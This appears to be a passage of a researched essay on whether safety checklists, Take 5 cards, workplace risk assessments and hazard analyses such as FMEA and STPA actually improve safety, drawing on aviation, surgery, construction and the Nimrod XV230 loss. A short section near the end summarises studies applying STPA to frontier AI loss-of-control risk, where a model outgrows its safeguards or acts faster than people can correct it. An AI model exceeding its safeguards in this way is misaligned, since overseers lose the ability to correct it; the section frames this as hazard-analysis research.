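The Geneva study comes closest to isolating the effect of the printed checklist. Cullati and colleagues counted an item as validated if one person confirmed it and another backed that up. Teams that used a printed checklist as a memory aid validated almost all the items in 20% of sign-outs, and teams without one never did. But the researchers didn't assign the printed checklists, and conscientious teams are more likely to use one. Teams also validated more during high-risk operations, whether or not the form was changed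 (29% against 15% at time-out, and 19% against 8% at sign-out). Apparently they could have validated more in other operations too, but made the extra effort where they thought it mattered.

A checklist can still be done at the wrong time after it is revised. *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* describes a revised WHO checklist whose sign-in was meant to happen before anesthesia but mostly happened after the time-out. In most cases, a nurse assistant handed the sheet to the nurse anesthetists to complete, without involving anyone else.

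### How an interrupted item comes to feel done

Airline pilots usually set an aircraft's switches from memory in a fixed order, called a flow, and then run a checklist to catch anything important that they missed. One pilot reads out an item, and the other looks at it and answers. Degani and Wiener (1990) studied this practice in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* by observing 42 crews on 72 flights, interviewing 15 pilots and collecting incident reports.

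One of their cases shows how an interruption can defeat a checklist. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines DC-9-82 stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah. The main tanks were empty, but the center tank still held enough fuel to finish the trip. Shortly after takeoff, a knob had come off the autopilot controls and distracted both pilots. The captain then called for the climb checklist earlier than usual, with the wing flaps still extended. The first officer, who was new to the aircraft, planned to read down to the hydraulic pumps and wait there for the order to retract the flaps. The order came before the first officer reached that item, and a radio call to change frequency followed. The first officer then resumed the checklist, probably without having switched on the center tank's pumps. The crew restarted the engines at about 12,000 feet and diverted to Las Vegas.

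A paper checklist does not mark where the pilot stopped, so the pilot has to keep the place in short-term memory, and almost any conversation can make them forget it. By the time the pilot is free again, the usual reminder to run the checklist may have passed. Before Northwest Flight 255 crashed at Detroit in 1987, new weather and runway information interrupted the crew's taxi checklist. By the time they had dealt with it, the aircraft was well past the part of the airport where pilots normally ran that list, and they took off without extending the flaps.

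A pilot who returns to a checklist must also judge which items are done. Dismukes and Berman (2010) point out in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* that pilots can confuse a memory of setting a switch today with memories of setting it on many earlier flights, the latest perhaps only a few hours ago. The skipped item then feels done, and a later glance may not correct the mistake. One crew stopped its checklist to wait for fuel, then skipped the only fuel item on any of its checklists. While taxiing, the pilot looked at the gauges and thought they seemed "about right", and noticed the shortage only at cruising altitude. Once someone announces that the checklist is complete, neither pilot has a reason to go back to it.

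Some checklists almost always get interrupted because they include an item that crews can't complete when they reach it. One crew leaving Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel arrived, put it off and took off without refueling. According to the crew's report, fuel was still not on board at that point of the checklist in about 75% of the airline's departures from Denver. If the item had come later in the checklist, most of those crews would not have had to remember to return to it.

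Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist failed to catch it. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found memory failures in 75 of 1,299 randomly chosen pilot reports, and missing cues were among the main themes. These records make it hard to say how often interruptions cause omissions on ordinary flights, because crews rarely report an interruption that did no harm.

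Observations of ordinary flights suggest that interruptions explain only some checklist errors. For the 2010 study, Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 flights at three airlines from the cockpit's spare seat. In 42 cases, pilots omitted an item, did it incompletely or did it wrongly. Some of these errors followed an interruption or a deferred item, but pilots often left out an item when nobody had visibly disturbed them.

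Many pilots keep their place on a checklist by sliding a thumb down the card, though the lines are often too close together for this to work well. Some airlines tell pilots to announce a "hold" when they stop, but most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed very rarely did. Degani and Wiener also describe an experiment in which a computer display dimmed each item after the pilot had completed it. Pilots made fewer errors and finished faster than with paper. In a second experiment, run in a flight simulator, the computer also sensed the state of the aircraft. Pilots again made fewer errors, but they were slower. The first experiment is better evidence for layout than any of the hospital studies, because it compared different ways of presenting a procedure without also changing who led it.

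### Looking without seeing

Berman recorded 194 departures from the checklist procedure on the 60 flights, or 3.2 per flight. Many were trivial, and Dismukes and Berman put the rate at well under 1% of the opportunities for error. In 43 cases a pilot answered without looking at the item, answered before looking, or said something was set when it was not, as when one captain answered "On" when an air supply was off.

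That captain may have looked. Somebody who has just set a switch, and has found it correctly set on hundreds of flights, expects it to be right and can misread a wrong setting. According to a pilot's account published by the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA eye-tracking studies found that pilots sometimes don't look and sometimes see what they expect. Berman could judge only which way a pilot's head was turned, so he couldn't tell the two failures apart in his count. Telling pilots to look at every switch would help with the first failure but do little about the second.

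Rushing a checklist makes it more likely that a crew will give the expected answer when the item has not been done. Before Delta Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas in 1988, the crew gave the expected answer to the flap item although the flaps were not extended. The cockpit recording shows less than a second between the question and the reply. Dismukes and Berman recommend that pilots go through checklists slowly and deliberately, and describe pointing at an item as one way to focus both pilots' attention on it. They acknowledge that a slow pace goes against how skill normally develops, because practiced tasks become fast and automatic, and that reading out a familiar list line by line feels clumsy.

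The second pilot is supposed to catch these mistakes but mostly doesn't. When a pilot failed to start a checklist, someone corrected it in 10 of 13 cases. When a pilot answered without looking, someone corrected it in seven of 43 cases, and when a pilot recited a list from memory, nobody corrected it in any of 17 cases. A missing checklist is easy to notice, but one done from memory or without looking sounds much like one done properly. The second pilot may also notice the mistake and decide that it isn't worth objecting.

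### Longer lists and more frequent use

A longer checklist would produce more omissions even if people checked each item as carefully as they would on a short one. Around 1990, one airline's Boeing 757 crews had 13 items to check between engine start and takeoff, and another's had 50. Degani and Wiener cite an estimate from nuclear power plants that people miss one item in 100 on a list without a way to tick items off, and three in 1,000 on a list with one. If these rates applied in a cockpit, and each omission were independent of the others, a crew would miss something on about 12% of runs through the shorter list and 39% through the longer one. With a way to tick items off, the figures would be 4% and 14%. The shorter list isn't necessarily safer, because the other 37 items go unchecked unless a computer checks them.

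Dismukes and Berman's counts provide a rough test of whether each check is also performed worse when checklists are longer. The table shows the number of departures from procedure in each phase of flight divided by the number of challenges and responses on the lists for that phase.

| Phase | Challenges and responses | Departures from procedure | Departures per challenge or response |
|---|---|---|---|
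| Before taxiing (three lists) | 80 | 83 | 1.0 |
| Taxiing out | 22 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Climb | 9 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Descent | 19 | 33 | 1.7 |
| Approach (two lists) | 22 | 30 | 1.4 |
| Taxiing in | 22 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Parking | 23 | 11 | 0.5 |

Crews did no better per line on the short climb list than on the longer list for taxiing out. The lists for approach and for taxiing in have the same number of lines, yet pilots deviated from procedure five times as often on approach, when they have much more to do. Timing seems to matter more than length, at least for lists in this range. The comparison is crude, because the line counts come from one aircraft type at one airline, while the deviations come from all 60 flights. The rate of deviations was not significantly higher on the 15 flights that were running late, although a sample that small could miss a moderate effect.

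Length can still change how people use a list. Degani and Wiener saw crews with long lists set switches as they read, instead of setting everything first and then checking it. Berman recorded the same shortcut 48 times, more often than any other departure from checklist procedure. One of the lists involved repeated nearly everything the pilots were supposed to have just done, so the shortcut let them go through the items once instead of twice, but it removed the second check that the list was meant to provide. Very short lists carry a risk too. Two of the six Boeing 757 crews that Degani observed never took out the card for the in-flight checklists on one leg, and Degani and Wiener thought that such a short list encouraged pilots to rely on memory.

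Checklists also grow for reasons that have little to do with the people who use them. After two flights at one airline landed with flight attendants still standing, a government inspector had the airline add a landing checklist item that required pilots to operate by hand a cabin sign that had been switching on automatically. Degani and Wiener warned that managers who use a checklist as a "dumping site" for past problems make pilots take the rest of it less seriously. This is plausible, but they did not measure the effect.

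The evidence on repetition is even thinner. Pilots on short routes run the full set of checklists three to ten times a day, and pilots on long routes once or twice. In interviews, long-haul pilots objected less to long lists, but Degani and Wiener watched crews at only one airline, which flew short and medium routes, so they couldn't compare how well the two groups performed. In surgery, *The surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 267 members of gynecological teams, found that "too many operations to check" was one of the gynecologists' two most common reasons for giving the time-out a lower rating. This shows that they found the repetition tiresome, but not whether they checked less carefully.

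There is still good reason to expect the procedural drift that the NTSB suspected in the Bedford pilots, because a careless check almost never has a visible result. On the 31 flights for which Dismukes and Berman traced consequences, 89% of departures from procedure had no discernible effect. But pilots with more time in their job and aircraft type departed from procedure about as often as newcomers. If repetition alone wore down the quality of checks, they should have done so more often. Experience may prevent some mistakes while encouraging others, and only a study that followed the same people over months or years could separate the two effects.

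## Do workplace risk assessments change how the work is done?

A workplace risk assessment, unlike a checklist of known steps, is supposed to change what people do about a hazard. *Should We Cut the Cards?* tested whether Take 5 cards do this by having one construction site in turn enforce them, make them optional and ban them.

### Enforcing and banning the cards

The site was part of an Australian infrastructure program run by an alliance of government and private companies. About 80 people worked there for several contractors, with 30 to 40 present each day. Before the trial, they handed in about 100 cards a month. They disagreed about how many the policy required, but on a strict reading it was more than 2,000, so they were completing less than 5% of the required cards. Management kept pressing for more by bringing up the cards at inductions and morning meetings, counting each completed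 card as a ticket in a monthly prize draw, and giving a separate prize for the best one. But apart from judging that prize, supervisors and safety staff rarely read a card unless there had been an incident.

A researcher visited three times a week for three months to learn how the crews normally worked and get them used to an observer. Site management then introduced four more phases.

| Phase | Rule for workers | Cards per working day |
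|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Management encourages cards | about 5 (100 a month) |
| Enforced (two weeks) | Three cards per person per day | 101 |
| Optional | No reminders or rewards | 8.7 |
| Banned | No cards | 0 reported |
| Optional again | No reminders or rewards | 11.0 |

Workers had helped choose the quota of three cards each a day. Managers reminded them of it throughout the day, and there was a site-wide reward for full compliance. With 30 to 40 people present, 101 cards a day means nearly everyone was meeting the quota. At five minutes each, the cards would have taken more than eight hours a day in total, or about one person's full shift. When the reminders and rewards stopped, the number of cards fell by 91%.

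To see whether the cards made workers more careful, the researcher tracked 40 "heedfulness markers", behaviors that suggest attention to oneself, colleagues, rules, equipment, surroundings or time. They included testing equipment, acting as a lookout for a colleague and going back for a forgotten item. For each of four contractors, the researcher sorted each behavior into one of five frequency bands, from "never" to "more than 50 times". Every behavior that applied to a contractor's work stayed in the same band whether the site enforced the cards or banned them.

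This is unsurprising, because workers kept writing cards in advance and in batches even in the enforced phase, when they had agreed to make a sincere effort. A few wrote them after the job, probably because describing what they had done was easier than working out what to do. No card visibly changed a plan in any phase, and when workers and supervisors recalled unusually well-planned jobs, none of them credited a card.

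The cards also left out many of the precautions that workers did take. Electricians chose methods and tools that kept them out of a confined space as much as possible, and people working on narrow raised walkways placed their tools where they wouldn't get in anyone's way. These precautions would have been hard to fit in the card's small boxes. Workers wrote down hazards and controls they could name in a few words, so a manager who read all the cards would have learned little about the site.

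### Cards as protection against blame

One crew found the cards useful enough to fill them in despite the ban, before a risky job that it hadn't done before. The workers told the researcher that they wanted to "cover their ass" in case something went wrong. On another day during the ban, heavy pipes fell off a crane in an incident involving the same crew. Site management told the crew to fill in a card afterwards for the same reason, when it was too late for the card to protect anyone from the falling pipes.

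*Should We Cut the Cards?* describes this use of the cards as a "social defence", an organizational ritual that mainly serves to contain anxiety. Some people worried about prosecution, but more often they vaguely feared criticism from inside the company. In a related trial, site managers cut back on written permits. Workers would have no permit to cover them after an accident, so the managers told them to put extra effort into their Take 5 cards, and some did.

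The fear has some basis, because investigators from regulators and contractors do examine the cards after an accident. Workers said that people commonly corrected a card or wrote a new one at that point, and sometimes rearranged the site to make it look as if it had had more controls. No worker described changing a site because of what was written on a card in any other situation.

Employers can also use the cards against the workers who fill them in. Dunham's *Failing to check the box* describes appeal decisions from British Columbia in which employers blamed injured workers for not listing a hazard on their card. Other employers argued that an injury, in one case a sprained wrist, could not have happened at work because the worker had not noted it on the card. According to Dunham, reviewers rarely accept the cards as proof of an employer's diligence. But after sawmill equipment crushed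 a worker's pelvis, one reviewer relied on a supervisor's opinion to suggest that a completed card might have prevented the accident. Dunham's cases don't show how often employers use the cards this way.

The researchers class Take 5 as "safety clutter", meaning work people do in the name of safety that doesn't make operations safer. Rae, one of the three researchers, had helped introduce the term in 2018. For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other organizations about how clutter builds up. A consultant said that companies add to their safety documents after every incident and never take anything out. An employers' representative said that written work methods had grown to 60 or 90 pages and nobody read them, so companies then added a Take 5 card that covered the same hazards.

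Workers in the trial still tended to speak well of the cards in general, but when asked about the job they were doing, none of them thought filling in a card made them safer. Experienced workers said the cards were good for novices, although they themselves had learned from mentors. Others said the cards made sense for riskier tasks, such as work at height or in confined spaces, but people doing those tasks didn't find them helpful either. The researchers call this the "Not for Me" effect, in which most people support a rule because they believe somebody else needs it. It could easily mislead a company that surveys its staff, because workers might agree that Take 5 improves safety even if none of them could name a card that had helped.

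### What the trial could have missed

The result on heedfulness makes a dramatic effect on attention unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one. The study grouped counts into broad bands, so a behavior seen six times in one phase and 20 times in another showed no change. Crews that already tested their equipment more than 50 times were in the top band and couldn't show an improvement. Many of the markers, such as joking with colleagues or eating popsicles to cool down, reveal little about whether someone is looking for hazards. Only two of the 40 concern the surroundings: talking about the weather and waiting for colleagues to finish before starting. The observer also knew which phase was under way.

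The cards might also be worthwhile if they changed a plan only occasionally. If the researcher had watched workers fill in 100 cards without seeing a plan change, the true rate of changes could still be as high as 3%, or three changed plans a day in the enforced phase. On a dangerous site, that might justify eight hours of paperwork. Workers often filled in the cards before they reached the job, which is stronger evidence against such a benefit than the absence of observed changes.

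The trial covered 80 people at one site for six months, which is far too little data to detect a change in serious injuries. It also couldn't test whether the cards teach novices anything over a period of years, because the phases were short and the site had few novices. The alliance that managed the site funded the study and had input into its research questions, but not its analysis.

The researchers expected readers to object that these crews had simply misused the cards. They reply that misuse was rampant even in conditions close to ideal, where managers believed in the cards, workers had agreed on how to use them, and an observer was present. That is a good answer for this site, but the researchers also say they are confident that the same thing happens wherever companies use Take 5. They base this on their visits to other Australian worksites and on a laboratory experiment in which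 fewer than half the participants used a Take 5 questionnaire while looking for hazards in pictures. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but they did not measure how common misuse is elsewhere.

Safety practitioners were divided when Bateman asked about the findings on the forum of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*. One said that clients often require the cards, so contractors trying to win work can't easily drop them. A health and safety manager recognized nearly everything in the study and said workers at the manager's own company had called its version pointless. The company was designing a replacement that would require no formal assessment for low-risk tasks and a fuller analysis for tasks with critical risks. Another practitioner argued that a Take 5 is really meant to get people talking about the job. Jop Havinga, who led the analysis of the trial, acknowledged that the study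 had not considered that function. However, in some crews one person filled in everybody's cards, which would have done little to start a discussion.

In an early forerunner of the cards, used in Quebec's mines in the 1960s, a supervisor checked the workplace, discussed a safety topic with each pair of workers and left them a completed card. In later versions, the workers filled out the cards themselves and the supervisor no longer visited.

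### Crews that plan by talking

Structured planning can help crews notice more hazards. Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner (2014), in *Experimental field testing of a real-time construction hazard identification and transmission technique*, tested a planning method with six construction crews. Before the change, the crews recognized and communicated 54% of the hazards in their work. With the new method, they identified 77% while planning and another 6% once work was under way. The crews started using the method at different times (a multiple-baseline design), which makes a general improvement across all crews a less likely explanation. The result doesn't show how often crews acted on the hazards they identified.

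Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (2026), studied 31 utility and construction organizations in the United States and Canada. Trained safety professionals rated the quality of crews' pre-job briefings and recorded the share of the most dangerous hazards, such as suspended loads and falls from more than four feet, that had a "direct control". This is a safeguard that still works if someone makes a mistake, such as a solid barrier or a fall-arrest system. Better briefings were associated with direct controls on a larger share of these hazards, and organizations with a larger share had lower rates of serious injury and death over longer periods.

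These are correlations, and they raise the same doubt as the studies of complete surgical checklists. Organizations with fewer past injuries also held better briefings, so a well-run company may simply do better at everything. Still, the ratings are closer to what matters than a count of cards. For example, the Construction Safety Research Alliance's *Pre-Job Safety Meeting Scorecard* gives credit when crew members name hazards and controls themselves and demonstrate that they understand them, which they can't do by filling in a booklet in the canteen.

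Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues argue in *Safety clutter* (2026) that clutter is a fault in how people carry out an activity, and that companies should usually repair the activity before they consider dropping it. They held focus groups with 29 experts and spent about 200 hours on 11 construction sites. A supervisor told them that one crew had heard about the same heat hazard in three meetings in one day for the same task. Crews should still talk about heat, so the fault in this case is the repetition. The Take 5 researchers are more pessimistic about repair, because companies have simplified the Take 5 cards before and then expanded them again whenever they wanted better records.

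The two positions can be reconciled, because the trial is good evidence against a generic card that one person fills in alone, while the other studies give some reason to expect more from a discussion about a particular job. None of these studies compared a card with a conversation of the same length, so it isn't clear how much of any benefit would come from talking and how much from spending more time on planning.

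### The employer's legal duty

Take 5 cards are usually a company's or client's requirement, but in the EU the law requires employers to assess risks to their workers. Under Directive 89/391/EEC, adopted in 1989, these assessments must cover the choice of equipment, and employers must take preventive measures where necessary. They may bring in outside experts but remain responsible. A company that buys a machine has to assess how its staff will use it, even though another company designed it. This makes the duty a close precedent for requiring assessments from organizations that use AI.

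EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, surveys employers every five years about how they manage risks. In 2024 it interviewed 41,458 workplaces in 30 countries. *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises* (2025) reports that 76% of workplaces in the EU said they carried out risk assessments regularly, much as in earlier rounds. Larger workplaces were more likely to say so, though the first findings give no breakdown by size. The survey left out workplaces with fewer than five employees, so the share among all employers is probably lower. Some of the remaining 24% may have done an assessment once and never repeated it.

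Among workplaces that did not assess risks regularly, 80% said they already knew the hazards and 78% said they had no major problems. These reasons are much like those of the experienced construction workers who thought Take 5 was meant for other people. Small workplaces complained less often than large ones that the procedure was too burdensome. They may well have fewer hazards, but an employer who hasn't looked systematically can't easily tell. EU-OSHA's *ESENER 2019 Policy brief* (2020) found that the smaller a workplace was, the more likely it was to report no risks, and warned that this did not mean the risks were absent.

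Across the EU, 62% of employers used an external provider for help with health and safety tasks in general. Countries differ widely in who does the risk assessments. Employers' own staff mainly carried them out in 84% of workplaces in Sweden and 80% in Denmark, but in only 7% in Slovenia and 6% in Spain. Yet Spain had the highest share of workplaces reporting regular assessments, at 95%, and Slovenia was close behind at 92%. Outsourcing evidently doesn't prevent high reported completion, and it may make it easier to achieve. These numbers don't show whether the people doing the work ever hear what the contractor wrote. EU-OSHA cautions that the figures also don't measure the quality of the assessments, and notes that some countries may legally require employers to hire a specialist service.

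All of these figures are self-reports. The interviewers spoke, mostly by phone, to the person who knew most about health and safety at each workplace, and asked whether the employer did something that the law requires. Participation was voluntary, which probably favored employers with something good to report. EU-OSHA tried to check this by asking a few questions of employers who refused to take part, but dropped the questions because only 16% of them answered. In its quality report on the survey, the agency also notes that not all workplaces claimed to comply with other legal duties, such as keeping sickness records (EU-OSHA, 2025). This shows that some employers were candid about their failings, but not that most were.

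Labor inspectors can more easily see whether an assessment exists and whether anyone has acted on it. But only 40% of EU workplaces reported an inspection visit in the previous three years, down from 49% in 2014. If visits were random, a workplace would have about a one-in-six chance of a visit each year.

Workplaces that regularly assess their risks may still leave out newer ones. Among workplaces with employees who regularly worked from home, 48% said in 2024 that their risk assessments covered home working, up from 31% in 2019. Only 4% of workplaces reported using none of the digital technologies in the survey, which ranged from office computers to robots, but only 43% had risk assessments that covered digital technology. At least half of the workplaces that used such technology therefore had not assessed its risks. Much of it was ordinary office equipment, and the risk that workplaces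 most often linked to it was prolonged sitting. In 2024, 7% of all workplaces and 21% of those in the information and communication sector said they used AI. Among workplaces that used any digital technology, 35% had consulted their employees about how it might affect their health and safety.

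## Why can a complete hazard analysis miss the hazards?

Teams of specialists who meet several times to analyze hazards avoid many of the problems with Take 5 cards. But they also overlook hazards, and sometimes they write one down and nobody deals with it.

### Two ways to analyze an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. Suppose a hospital wants to know how a pump that delivers a strong painkiller could harm someone.

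The best-known method in hospitals is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which aerospace and car companies also use. A team from several professions draws a flowchart of the process, from the doctor's prescription to the nurse disconnecting the pump. For each step, the team lists what could go wrong, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability, where a high detectability score means that staff would probably not notice the failure in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the team designs controls for the failures with the highest numbers. The scores below are invented, but the scales come from *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), which used them with staff at a Finnish children's hospital department.

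| Failure | Severity (1–5) | Occurrence (1–5) | Detectability (1–4) | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse enters ten times the intended rate | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Nobody hears the pump's alarm | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Battery runs out while staff move the patient | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The team would start with the typing error, perhaps by programming a maximum rate into the pump. But if one member persuaded the others that a nurse would probably spot the wrong rate, the detectability score would drop to 2 and the priority number to 20, and the alarm would come first. (One of the Finnish teams analyzed real pumps. It listed six failures and suggested pumps that send their alerts straight to nurses over Wi-Fi.)

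Multiplying the scores is itself questionable, because they only put failures in order. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) shows how this distorts the ranking on the more common ten-point scales. Two failures scored 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8, with severity listed first, both get 192. Raising severity by one point takes the first to 256 but the second only to 216.

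System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe instructions as well as broken parts. It has four steps, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) outlines. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as the patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a higher dose than the patient can tolerate. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. The doctor instructs the nurse, the nurse sets the pump, and the pump doses the patient, while information about the patient's condition flows back the other way. The third step is to take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. For pausing the infusion, the answers might look like this:

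| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The patient's breathing slows, but the nurse leaves the pump running |
| Someone takes it in the wrong situation | The nurse pauses the pump during a painful procedure |
| Wrong timing | The nurse pauses the pump only after the patient has stopped breathing |
| Wrong duration | The nurse pauses the pump for a scan and restarts it hours late |

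Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. For example, a doctor might use the electronic record to order a pause in the infusion while the nurse is with another patient, and the record might not alert the nurse. The pump doesn't sound an alarm because it is running at the rate it was set to. Every part works as designed, but the patient still gets too much of the drug. A team that only asks how each part could fail may well miss this.

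Both methods depend on expert judgment, but at different points. An FMEA team that lists 50 failures has to agree on 150 scores. STPA doesn't use scores, but the analysts have to decide which people and machines belong in the diagram, and they never examine a controller they leave out. Ten control actions raise 40 questions before anyone writes a scenario. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which proposes using language models to help, calls STPA labor-intensive and says it needs experts.

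### Hours, meetings and absent colleagues

The usual estimate for a hospital FMEA is 96 hours of staff time. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (2012), calculated it by multiplying an average of eight meetings by 1.5 hours and eight people. Westgard (2012) quotes the estimate in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* It is rough, because the numbers of meetings and people come from different sets of published studies, and it excludes preparation. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, reviewed 56 hospital studies and found teams that met twice and one that met 19 times.

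The table sets that average beside two of the Finnish analyses and a London study of intravenous antibiotics from Shebl's thesis.

| Analysis | People | Hours of meetings | Person-hours | Failures listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart pumps, Finland | 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Brain injury care, Finland | 6 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| Antibiotics, London (each of two teams) | 7 | 6 | 42 | 50 |
| Average of published studies | 8 | 12 | 96 | not given |

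Färlin-Helin and colleagues list times that add up to about 100 person-hours for all eight of their analyses, roughly the estimate for a single analysis. They acknowledge that their teams spent less time and found fewer failures than teams in earlier studies. Some of the processes were small, such as the use of glass bottles for pasteurizing breast milk, which may partly explain the short lists of failures.

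Even with less effort required, staff completed only eight of the 19 analyses they suggested over six months. In seven cases the participants had no time, in three the person in charge thought an FMEA unnecessary, and one unit couldn't think of a suitable process. The department's staff volunteered for the eight they completed, which suggests that they had little against the method itself, although lack of time is an easy excuse.

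Shebl also struggled to recruit staff in London, where 14 of the 70 people invited took part. To save time, one team chose to score failures individually between meetings, but only two of its seven members did, so the team scored them together. *Failure mode and effects analysis*, an account from community practice, describes the same problem at a clinic. Staff who were given parts of the analysis to do on their own made little progress because they lacked time and confidence. It worked better to hold weekly sessions with a facilitator that people could join when they were free.

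Too little time can also affect which failures a team finds. *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes a radiotherapy course in which discussion time was short and the groups mainly came up with failures common in routine practice. Staff are most likely to know about those failures already.

### Two teams and the same antibiotics

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, tested whether two teams would reach the same result. Both teams analyzed how hospital staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high. The teams came from two London hospitals in the same trust that shared antibiotic guidelines. Each team had seven members, including a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist. Both teams followed the same instructions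 and ground rules and met four times for 90 minutes.

The teams drew similar flowcharts, and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. They gave none of those 17 the same priority number, and the second team's numbers for them added up to almost four times the first team's. Both teams listed a nurse not hearing about a new order, a problem much like the one in the pump example. The first team gave it a priority number of 14 and the second gave it 210. Both also listed doses given at the wrong time, which the first team thought happened once or twice a year and the second thought happened every three or four days.

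These differences would have changed what the hospitals did. The two teams' lists of the five most urgent failures did not overlap. If the trust had acted on every failure with a priority number of at least 168, it would have addressed three failures from the first team's analysis and 34 from the second's.

The results seem to depend on who was on the team. The first team included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. The second had four pharmacists and put two pharmacy reviews in its flowchart. This is only one comparison of two teams, but radiotherapy departments have found similar disagreement. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, people scored the same 34 failures separately, and for half of the failures at least one kind of score varied by more than five points on a ten-point scale. *Failure modes and effects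 analysis for surface-guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* reports that physicists and therapists scored detectability significantly differently for 44% of failures, possibly because the physicists had designed many of the checks and knew more about what they covered.

In their 2012 study, Shebl and colleagues compared the antibiotic analyses with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had spent a combined 84 person-hours analyzing how staff give these drugs, but neither had listed the kind of failure involved in nine of the incidents. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the reports.

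The reported incidents also suggest that the teams overestimated how often failures happen and how much harm they do. This evidence is weaker, because staff report very few of their errors, which can make failures look rarer than they are. One study that Shebl and colleagues cite found that voluntary reports captured about 1% of prescribing errors. But underreporting can't explain why both lists omitted a failure that staff did report.

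### STPA in comparisons and on AI systems

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people with little or no experience identified software safety requirements more effectively with STPA than with FMEA. STPA took them 22 minutes longer on average, and they found the two methods about equally easy to use. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends the method to systems that use machine learning. The extended version identified hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer.

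A longer list of hazards can still miss what will go wrong. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that it is hard to tell whether any method finds all the causes of a hazard. One way to check is to compare the analysis with what happens over the system's lifetime, as Shebl and colleagues did on a small scale.

Recent work on AI has mostly applied STPA to the most capable models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers a model that becomes more capable or more autonomous than its safeguards were designed for. It concludes that the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. STPA suits this problem because it can identify hazards that arise without a malfunction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*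 makes the same point about AI that behaves exactly as its developers trained it to, and adds that people may be too slow to correct a much faster system. But meeting this requirement depends on accurately measuring what the model can do, and STPA doesn't provide that measurement.

It was still unclear in 2025 what this work would cost an AI company or how the company would benefit. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends finding out with a small trial, in which one or two people analyze a single threat. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. Most organizations that only use AI have no such person on staff. They would also have trouble with the second step, because they need the provider's help to draw the provider's part of the control diagram.

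### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed into a compartment and touched a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, a file that should identify the aircraft's hazards and show how the operator controls them. It had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

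*The Nimrod Review* (2009) reports Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. Its summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, shows that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had listed the fatal hazard, a fire risk from the duct, as H73 but had not properly assessed it. H73 was among the 40% of hazards that BAE left "Open" and the 30% that it left "Unclassified".

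The ministry's project team and QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice, could have caught this. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ's signature was compliance theater because it recorded a review that had not taken place.

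Haddon-Cave blamed all this mainly on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for dangers, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The Bedford pilots may have reasoned similarly about a check that had never found a fault. The Nimrod's 30-year record was also less reassuring than it looked, because British Aerospace had added the permanent air-to-air refueling system only in about 1989, and the air force had been flying the aircraft much harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

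Time and money were also short. The ministry was reorganizing and trying to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years. The project team gave the safety case to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and BAE rushed its part and cut corners. These pressures help explain the poor analysis, but they are a bad excuse for signing off without reading the reports, because reading them would have taken very little of the four years. Haddon-Cave also held individuals responsible and criticized ten, including two senior officials who had overseen the cuts.

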